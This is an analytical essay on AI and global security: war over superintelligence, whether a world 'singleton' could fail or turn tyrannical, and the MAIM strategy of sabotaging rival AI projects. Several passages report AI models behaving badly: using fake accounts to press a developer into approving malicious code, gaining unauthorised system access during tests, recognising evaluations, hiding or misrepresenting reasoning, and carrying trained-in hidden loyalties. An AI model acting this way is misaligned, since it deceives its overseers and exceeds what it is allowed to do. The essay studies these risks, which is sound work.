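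In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that countries could best reduce the risk of war over AI by finding a credible way to commit not to misuse superintelligence. In the example, B would need a way to guarantee A its 0.6. Delaney suggests that much better lie detection might help, since leaders could then show that they intended to keep a treaty. But a sincere leader can change their mind or lose an election, so the guarantee would need to rest on something more permanent than a leader's intentions.

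### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to forming a singleton by force. If AI could reliably disarm a nuclear-armed state, coercing that state would become much easier, and it would have much more reason to strike first.

Fearon, who helped explain why shifts in power cause wars, doubts that AI would produce a shift this large. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he imagines how a nuclear state could respond to an attacker using AI. If the AI tries to hack its weapons control systems, the state can disconnect them from outside networks. If the AI makes missile defence nearly perfect, the state can smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, perhaps by the same routes as illegal drugs. Its generals can also choose plans by tossing coins in private, and even a superintelligence couldn't predict the results without information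 it has no way to get.

His strongest argument is that nobody can fully rehearse a disarming strike, which has to work the first time against an arrangement of forces the attacker has never fought. Suppose the defender has 200 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 13%, and few leaders would risk several of their own cities on those odds. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker could miss only about one target in 1,900 on average.

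But the failures might not be independent. An AI would not have to hunt down 200 launchers if it could find a flaw in the system that sends their orders, or manipulate the people who run it. Fearon admits he does not know what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who liken the powers of a superintelligence to those people once ascribed to gods. Humans may be as poorly placed to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power as gorillas are to judge how humans could defeat them.

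Fearon objects that if an AI can do anything physics permits, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research at once, and that it would be foolish to race for powers that nobody could trust their own government to use. He is right that assuming unlimited capability leaves no other policy to discuss, but an assumption can be inconvenient for policy and still be true. His countermeasures of moving weapons, changing command systems and smuggling bombs abroad might also take years, whereas an intelligence explosion might give the defender only months.

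Fearon's case is therefore stronger against a slowly growing lead than against a sudden one. It also has little bearing on a singleton that states join willingly. Even if he is right, his countermeasures could make the world more dangerous. An arsenal dispersed in secret, with some bombs already hidden in foreign cities, would be hard to protect from theft or accident. Brundage points out that a state that merely believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

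### The American monopoly of 1945–49

The closest historical test ran from July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own.

Some Americans wanted to keep any rival from getting the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic facilities of any country that was not a firm ally before they became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control of atomic energy.

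The United States first sought international control of atomic energy by consent. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and most dangerous atomic plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that a state that seized those on its own territory would not gain a monopoly and the others would have time to respond. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto, to which the Soviet Union strongly objected.

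Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls. Until those controls were in place, America would have had to trust the Soviet Union not to build any weapons. Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved its report on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement. Better terms might not have saved it, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb.

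The United States did not use force, partly because its atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make Moscow surrender, or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In the month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for it. Many officials also found the idea of starting a war repugnant, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

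An American attack on the Soviet Union in the 1940s would have meant heavy losses and an uncertain outcome. The coming shift in power was also limited, because a Soviet bomb would end America's advantage without leaving America at Moscow's mercy. The case shows that a state can lose its monopoly on a terrible weapon without going to war, but it is much weaker evidence about a lead that its holder could make permanent. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a monopoly on AGI might last almost for ever, which would give the side that expects to lose the race far more reason to act first. Unlike an atomic bomb, AGI might also help design better versions of itself, and a leader who refused to burn cities might be willing to disable a rival's weapons without killing anyone.

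Later cases add only a little evidence. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. No state has launched a major attack on a nuclear power to stop it from getting stronger, but none has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

### The danger of blocking a singleton

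Preventing a singleton is also dangerous, because a state that wants to stop a rival from founding one may have to use force. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, considers what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. It recommends that the government consider extreme options, including military strikes on the Chinese data centres, even before the AGI exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping rivals in check through standing threats of sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening to attack one another to enforce limits on AI, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

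Blocking may also have to continue indefinitely, whereas a singleton has to form only once. Suppose each attack on a rival's AI programme delays it by three years and carries a 5% chance of starting a general war. On these made-up numbers, ten attacks would hold the rival back for 30 years but carry a 40% chance of war at some point, twice the 20% that the earlier comparison assigned to forming the singleton. If the delay gave states time to negotiate a safer arrangement, one or two attacks might still be worth the risk. But an attacker might hit the most careful project, because it was the easiest to find, leaving a more reckless one to continue.

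Refusing a shared authority can be dangerous even when the refusal is peaceful. The United States and the Soviet Union each had understandable reasons to reject the other's plan in 1946, and by refusing, both avoided an authority they did not trust. The arms race that followed produced about 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986. President Kennedy later put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis would end in war at between one in three and even.

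## How a singleton could fail or turn tyrannical

Anyone asked to accept a singleton worries, as Washington and Moscow did in 1946, that they might never be able to remove it. An AI sovereign might be misaligned, a small group might seize control of it, or a decent government might decay over generations. The founders might make an honest mistake permanent, or the singleton might collapse after everyone had come to depend on it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson wants scholars to look for new drawbacks of stronger governance as well as new benefits, and AI creates several such drawbacks.

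### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom lists several outside pressures that limit the damage a bad state can do. A bad singleton would face none of them, because nobody would be outside it. Rivals may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of the population may emigrate. Foreign technology and science may gradually get in, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. East Germany faced most of these pressures. About three million people left before the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961, those who stayed could watch West German television, and the regime fell soon after Hungary opened an escape route in 1989.

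A singleton's long-term safety depends heavily on whether it could recover from tyranny, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose a free state has a 1% chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and outside pressure gives each tyranny a 4% chance each year of becoming free again. In the long run, about 80% of states would be free at any time. Now suppose a tyrannical singleton never falls. For a free singleton to have an 80% chance of still being free after 1,000 years, its yearly chance of turning tyrannical could be at most about 0.022%, roughly 1/45 of an ordinary state's. Even then, it would have only an 11% chance of still being free after 10,000 years, while about 80% of states in a world of many states would be free.

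Avoiding a singleton does not rule out a world tyranny, however. Bostrom points out that one state or elite might still gain a decisive technology and use it to harm or rob everyone else. A singleton founded beforehand might have shared the technology's benefits more fairly.

### Why a world tyranny might not fall

Popular uprisings have rarely brought down totalitarian regimes. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan attributes their end mainly to defeat in war, as with Nazi Germany, and to less committed new leaders, as after the deaths of Stalin and Mao. In a 2005 Econlib post, he calls succession the key to a regime's longevity. A totalitarian state with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with,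 so it could avoid that exposure.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000 (quoted in Econlib 2008). He lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a totalitarian *world* government can hardly exist beside nearly 200 independent countries. The 25% is more informative, but it is still a guess based on a handful of regimes. North Korea also complicates the theory that free neighbors undermine totalitarian regimes, because its ruling family has twice passed power from father to son with a free and much richer Korea next door.

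Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to manage catastrophic risks could make a greater threat more likely. A supporter of a singleton could accept the 25% risk and still disagree, because a singleton that starts with that risk would still eventually be safer than a plural world with a steady 0.3% yearly risk of extinction. It would take about 96 years, compared with about 74 at the earlier figure of 20%.

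That comparison counts tyranny as a failure, but not every standard of safety does. A stable tyranny may meet a standard that requires only human survival, perhaps more easily than a free society could, because it can ban any research it fears. It fails a standard that also requires human control of the future, because an AI or a single dictator holds that control and everyone else has lost the power to change how they live.

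A singleton could become tyrannical without a coup or a wicked founder. Its officials would have to decide which uses of computers were dangerous. People would blame them for any disaster they failed to prevent, but few would notice the harmless research they banned, so the officials would have reason to widen the ban a little each year. They might then start watching people who complained. In a world of independent countries, those critics could publish abroad, and voters could see whether countries with looser rules had come to harm.

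### Rulers who need nobody's help

Past rulers have depended on people who could refuse to obey. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, hardliners planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a check on tyranny, which is a ruler's need for soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems replace these people, a head of state could demand systems that obey one person even when the orders are illegal. An insider at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries might use systems that share it. A few executives or officials might also have sole access to AI that plans,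 persuades and hacks better than anyone who could oppose them.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, each with an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 1%. If copies of one AI hold all 20 posts, they will probably make the same choice, so the chance could be as high as 80%. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join the winning side, so human plotters have better odds than 1%, though they still have to worry about every refusal.

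Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. A singleton would need these safeguards even more than a state does, because anyone who captured it would control the whole world, with surveillance and enforcement already in place and no other countries to contend with. The plotters would also have to trust their AI with the means of seizing power, and a misaligned AI could then keep that power for itself.

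### How well can anyone check an AI sovereign?

An AI that ruled alone could resist human plotters, but everyone's safety would depend on its goals. Recent attempts to check much weaker systems give some idea of how confident anyone could be about those goals.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from the company's own Claude models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of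 misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the models' limited abilities at the time. Limited ability could not be a reason to trust an AI sovereign, which has to be capable enough to overpower everyone else.

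Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

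Passing safety tests is much weaker evidence that an AI is aligned if a misaligned AI can recognise the tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is seriously misaligned, and that an aligned AI always passes. If a misaligned AI would pass only 1% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.25%. If it recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 18%.

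Developers can also miss incidents that have already happened. On four occasions, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. Staff came across the missing records while collecting material for METR. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, though Claude itself did the closer reading of the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

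Outside scrutiny evidently helped, but it depended on the company's cooperation. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, citing the need to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

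In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The auditor of an AI sovereign would be weaker than METR, since it would depend on the sovereign for its survival as well as its access.

All this evidence concerns one company in 2025 and 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Methods may improve, perhaps with AI's help. For now, outside reviewers can say that a model is probably safe while it is weak, but this is far from showing that a much stronger model would be safe as a permanent ruler. No test can fully settle that question, because nobody can observe how an AI uses supreme power until it has it.

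### Honest mistakes made permanent

An AI sovereign that did exactly what its founders wanted could still do great harm if they wanted the wrong thing. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Slavery was profitable and widespread, and it might have lasted much longer if events had gone differently. If sincere people in 1700 had founded a world authority that could preserve their values for ever, it might still be enforcing slavery today.

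In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that choices made this century might shape the future permanently, in reply to the objection that the effects of any decision fade with time. Values have changed partly because leaders die, societies compete and each generation revises what it inherits. Institutions run by AGI, much longer lives and the ability to design one's successors could weaken all these sources of change.

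Even sensible founders could get something important wrong. If they have an independent 90% chance of being right about each of ten major moral questions, they have only a 35% chance of being right about all ten. Founders in 1700 might not have known which questions to ask.

MacAskill argues that a society that wants to keep its options open may need to lock in a few rules, such as protections for free debate and limits on concentrated power, to stop anyone from closing those options. This is an argument for a singleton with very few fixed goals, and against an unregulated plural world, where competition might lock in values that nobody chose.

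### When the centre breaks

A singleton could also fail by breaking down. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Recovery was possible because most computers still worked and engineers knew how to repair the ones that didn't. If one AI ran the world's power grids, policing and defences against rogue AI, a single bad update could disable them all, perhaps generations after people had forgotten how to run them.

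Dependence on a distant centre has made past collapses worse. After Roman rule in Britain ended in the early fifth century, coins fell out of general use and the large pottery industries disappeared within a few decades. People had relied on specialists and trade routes that the empire supported, and they could not replace these locally.

A singleton might instead split. Yugoslavia held together under Tito, who died in 1980, but broke up in a series of wars that began in 1991. The factions of a divided singleton might inherit the most powerful AI in the world without the inspections, warning systems and habits of deterrence that independent powers build up over decades. A breakup need not be catastrophic. The Soviet Union also broke up in 1991, and by 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the nuclear weapons on their territory. However, they had an established government in Moscow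 to take the weapons, and other powers to help arrange and pay for the transfer.

### Could a constitution restrain it?

Founders could write limits into a singleton's constitution, but a limit is weak if the ruler can drop it. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped a unilateral commitment to slow or stop development if the company could not give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei may be right, but people living under a singleton would want some limits that their ruler could not change for the sake of flexibility.

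Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies within itself. People could move between them and copy what worked, which would restore some of the protections of a plural world. The centre would lose little of its strength, because it could still control dangerous technology everywhere. This diversity would help reveal honest mistakes, but a bad centre could abolish it. China, for example, promised that Hong Kong could keep its own system until 2047, but in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law under which courts have jailed many of the city's opposition politicians.

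Separation of powers goes further by giving several bodies the means to stop the centre. For example, five bodies might each have an independent 10% chance of approving an abusive order and a 10% chance of refusing a necessary one.

| Who has to approve | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single body | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
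| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A singleton governed by majority vote among five bodies is both safer and more effective than one with a single ruler, as long as the bodies can vote quickly enough and make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same AI model for advice, they might all be wrong at the same time, and the advantage would disappear.

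The vote also has to bind whoever controls the weapons. Daniel Deudney, who favours a federation with no hierarchy above its members, takes the early United States as one of the models in *Bounding Power* (2007). Its central government was small and its states had their own militias. Spreading armed force this way made tyranny difficult but secession possible, and about 700,000 people died in the Civil War. In a singleton, a branch with its own army might likewise refuse to obey, and the world would be multipolar again. One compromise is to split the codes of a single enforcement system among several bodies, as the Intelsat plan would split the model weights. No branch could then use the system alone, and none would have a separate army.

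Sunset clauses, which make powers expire on a fixed date, need someone who can enforce the date. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months in office, and for about three centuries they stepped down. The limit failed when Sulla and Caesar commanded armies more loyal to them than to the state, and AI enforcers could be even more loyal to a ruler. Renewal can also become a formality. The American state of emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, lapses unless the president extends it each year, and presidents have done so for more than four decades.

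A real possibility of expiry makes the protection less durable. Suppose voters decide every ten years whether to renew the singleton's powers, with a 5% chance each time that the powers lapse. The powers would then have only a 36% chance of lasting two centuries. Founders could reduce this conflict between expiry and durability by making leaders' terms and most laws expire, while keeping the ban on dangerous AI in force until voters approved a replacement.

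A singleton with a narrow mandate would have less power to abuse. It might be allowed to stop dangerous AI projects but have no say over taxes, religion or crime. But legal wording is a weak barrier, because officials and judges can stretch it. The American Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power covered wheat a farmer grew to feed animals on his own farm.

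A physical limit would be harder to exceed. An authority that had inspectors and a switch to disable advanced chips, but no army or police, could not easily run a tyranny. It would still be dangerous if the economy depended on AI, because it could ruin any country by disabling its chips. It might also be unable to control a great power that made its own chips without the switch. And if a few ordinary computers were ever enough to build a catastrophic AI, the authority would need most of the powers of a police state to prevent it.

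## Whether threats of sabotage can keep rivals in check

If a singleton is too dangerous to create, the great powers might instead stop one another from building superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will do this anyway, because none of them will accept a rival gaining an overwhelming lead in AI or losing control of a powerful system. A state that tries to gain dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has less reason to start. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and want governments to make it as stable as they can.

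### How MAIM would work

The threats form an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it finds something alarming, it secretly sabotages the work, for instance by corrupting a training run so that the failure looks like an ordinary fault. If the project continues, the state moves on to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step the rival has a chance to back down.

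MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently. Under MAD, neither side can prevent a nuclear attack, but each can destroy the attacker afterwards. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has superintelligence, because it might be unable to retaliate afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, likens this to American efforts to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

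MAIM needs five things to work. States have to see how far their rivals have got, recognize when a project has become intolerable, and have enough time to act. Their sabotage has to set the project back so far that the project isn't worth attempting. And a state that holds back has to be confident that its rivals won't attack it anyway.

### Seeing a project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's progress to know when to sabotage it. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model developed for much less than its American competitors spent. A government may miss such a breakthrough and act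 too late, or it may see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and attack for no reason.

The chance of a false alarm grows with time. If a state reviews its rival's progress every month and has a 1% chance each time of wrongly deciding that it has to attack, it has about an 11% chance of making at least one such mistake within a year and about a 70% chance within ten years. The state could demand stronger evidence before it acts, but then it would be more likely to miss a real threat.

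Arnold adds that spying could make matters worse. Hackers who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, and each side has reason to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Rivals would indeed spy on and fear one another without MAIM, but an announced policy of sabotaging the most advanced projects gives each side another reason to hide them.

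*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they had released. More than two dozen sources told Mills that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. A foreign government that judged American progress by released products would be badly out of date, and even one that stole internal test results might be misled.

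The article also gives some support to the view that rivals can detect each other's progress. If that many people will talk to a reporter, an intelligence service with hackers and paid informants can probably learn much more. The companies also don't always hide their progress. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But it is easier to learn that a powerful model exists than to learn what it is doing. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Rivals would then see less of how the companies use them, including for AI research, the use that matters most to MAIM.

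### A line that is hard to recognize

Hendrycks proposes that states treat an "intelligence recursion" as intolerable. In a recursion, many AIs do AI research and design their own successors without human involvement, which might lead to an intelligence explosion.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects in *Refining MAIM* that AI will not go from helping researchers to replacing them on any particular day. Each new model takes over a little more of the work, so a state can approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers can't avoid that point by training models for other purposes, because a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research. After training, developers can also add abilities they did not foresee.

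Recent experience supports this objection. Even with Anthropic's own risk report, METR could not be sure whether the company's July models had crossed its threshold for automated research, and a foreign spy would usually know less than METR did.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has brought down the power grid. If states misunderstand one another about AI, one can use a small act of sabotage to signal that a rival's project has gone too far.

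This last suggestion works only if the target recognizes the sabotage as a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone's knowing who was responsible. That is true of the damage, since sabotage can ruin a training run whether or not the saboteur is identified. But engineers who think they have found a software fault will repair it and carry on, so a state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to give up some of the secrecy that protects it from retaliation.

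The time available to stop a recursion depends on how fast it runs. A state that needed six months to confirm a recursion and prepare its response could stop one that took a year, but not one that took four months. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections say that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks a recursion might be too fast to stop, and would set the limit much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to see and take years to build, but the world would also have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits, and MAIM would then resemble a treaty that its members enforce by sabotage.

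### Would sabotage stop anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is an easy target. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but only by spending time and money it needs for the race.

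Abecassis replies that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Engineers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI hardware may be more varied and more widely dispersed. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney similarly warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers can rebuild data centres or move their training elsewhere.

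How reliable the sabotage has to be depends on what the racing state hopes to gain. In the table below, superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that builds it, and the state ends up with −20 if sabotage stops its project. Restraint is worth 20, because the state keeps its security and its ordinary AI.

| Chance that sabotage stops a racing state | Extra punishment for racing | Chance of an attack on a state that holds back | Value of racing | Value of restraint |
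|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 0% | 4 | 20 |
| 60% | None | 0% | 28 | 20 |
| 60% | 50 if stopped | 0% | −2 | 20 |
| 80% | None | 50% | 4 | 0 |

With no extra punishment and no false alarms, sabotage has to stop the project at least two-thirds of the time to make restraint the better choice. If superintelligence is worth 1,000, sabotage has to succeed about 96% of the time. States that can't promise such reliable sabotage might also threaten targets unrelated to AI. That could restore deterrence, as in the third row, but Abecassis warns that threats to punish are more likely to escalate than threats to block.

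Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in their 2025 RAND essay *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, question whether restraint leaves a state any better off than being sabotaged. The state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or its rivals wreck it. If both outcomes were worth −20, any chance of success would make racing the better choice. This objection is strong against a demand to stop all AI development but weaker against MAIM as its designers describe it, because a state that gave up only its bid for superintelligence could keep the rest of its AI industry.

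Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend resources on protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused every demand for inspections, its rivals would at least know that it was determined to race.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. Delaney assumes the United States is in the lead and multiplies three probabilities: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. By Delaney's own definitions, however, the first two steps are enough to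 produce the delay, so its chance is 42%. The 25% figure is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also backs down.

### Escalation and reassurance

Fear of retaliation might deter a state from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China believed that threat, it might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on the data centres that the grid supplies, in which case MAIM would be a much weaker deterrent.

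Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear the opposite, that states would be too ready to attack. Each side would study the other's AI projects obsessively, without knowing when they had become dangerous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by Mazarr, repeats their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that superintelligence makes states want to attack whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that war would be less likely with an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections than in a race with no rules.

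RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* shows why rules might matter. In its simplest model, the United States and China play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. With only one round, neither side can be rewarded later for restraint, so the model describes a world in which the talks and inspections have failed.

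The last row of the earlier table shows why reassurance matters. Sabotage stops racing states 80% of the time, which would normally be enough to deter them. But if a state that holds back still faces a 50% chance of attack, it does better to race. With these payoffs, deterrence fails once that chance exceeds 40%. A more aggressive policy can therefore make a rival less cautious if it also targets states that hold back.

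The leading state would also find it hard to promise convincingly that it will behave well after it wins. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that safeguard. This would be more reassuring than a verbal promise, but Chinese officials would need to inspect the models, and the US government might not want to limit its own options.

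China might not want to attack in any case. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to use the technology better. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. This strategy works only if the follower can catch up before the leader's advantage becomes permanent.

### Stability without the threat to attack

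In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would prepare its society to survive attacks and accidents involving AI, with better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure, public training and plans to keep working when systems fail.

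Mazarr argues that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence stable in the Cold War, when neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM makes a first strike the normal response to danger. Under Resilient Equilibrium, both sides would spread out and protect their data centres, so that an attack would achieve little and the victim could still retaliate. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

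The proposal relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. An AI might transform programming years before it transformed biology or manufacturing, and no single advance would leave one country defenseless against another. Mazarr expected a series of separate emergencies, possibly starting within months. The hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, fits that forecast. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible. The breakthroughs that shocked researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI fit the forecast less well. Mazarr accepts that a single decisive threshold could change the situation.

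Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy also relies on resilience and draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. It is meant to avoid disaster and keep America's options open, not to win the race or slow it down.

These plans would reduce the temptation to start a war, but would do less to address the risk of losing control of AI. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment, but if each country remains free to build superintelligence, the rest of the world still depends on both to align it. A society with excellent cybersecurity and backup generators would cope better with a terrorist's AI than with a misaligned superintelligence that could outwit its defenders.

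A country would also struggle to combine resilience measures with MAIM. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and security weak enough for rivals to see inside. Mazarr wants the same facilities hidden, dispersed and protected. Sabotage makes more sense to someone who expects superintelligence to escape control, and resilience to someone who thinks war is the greater risk.

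### The record of nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the longest test of whether threats can keep the peace between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have never used them against each other. But this record doesn't prove that the risk is tiny, because even with a 0.9% risk of nuclear use each year, the chance of going 77 years without it would be about 50%.

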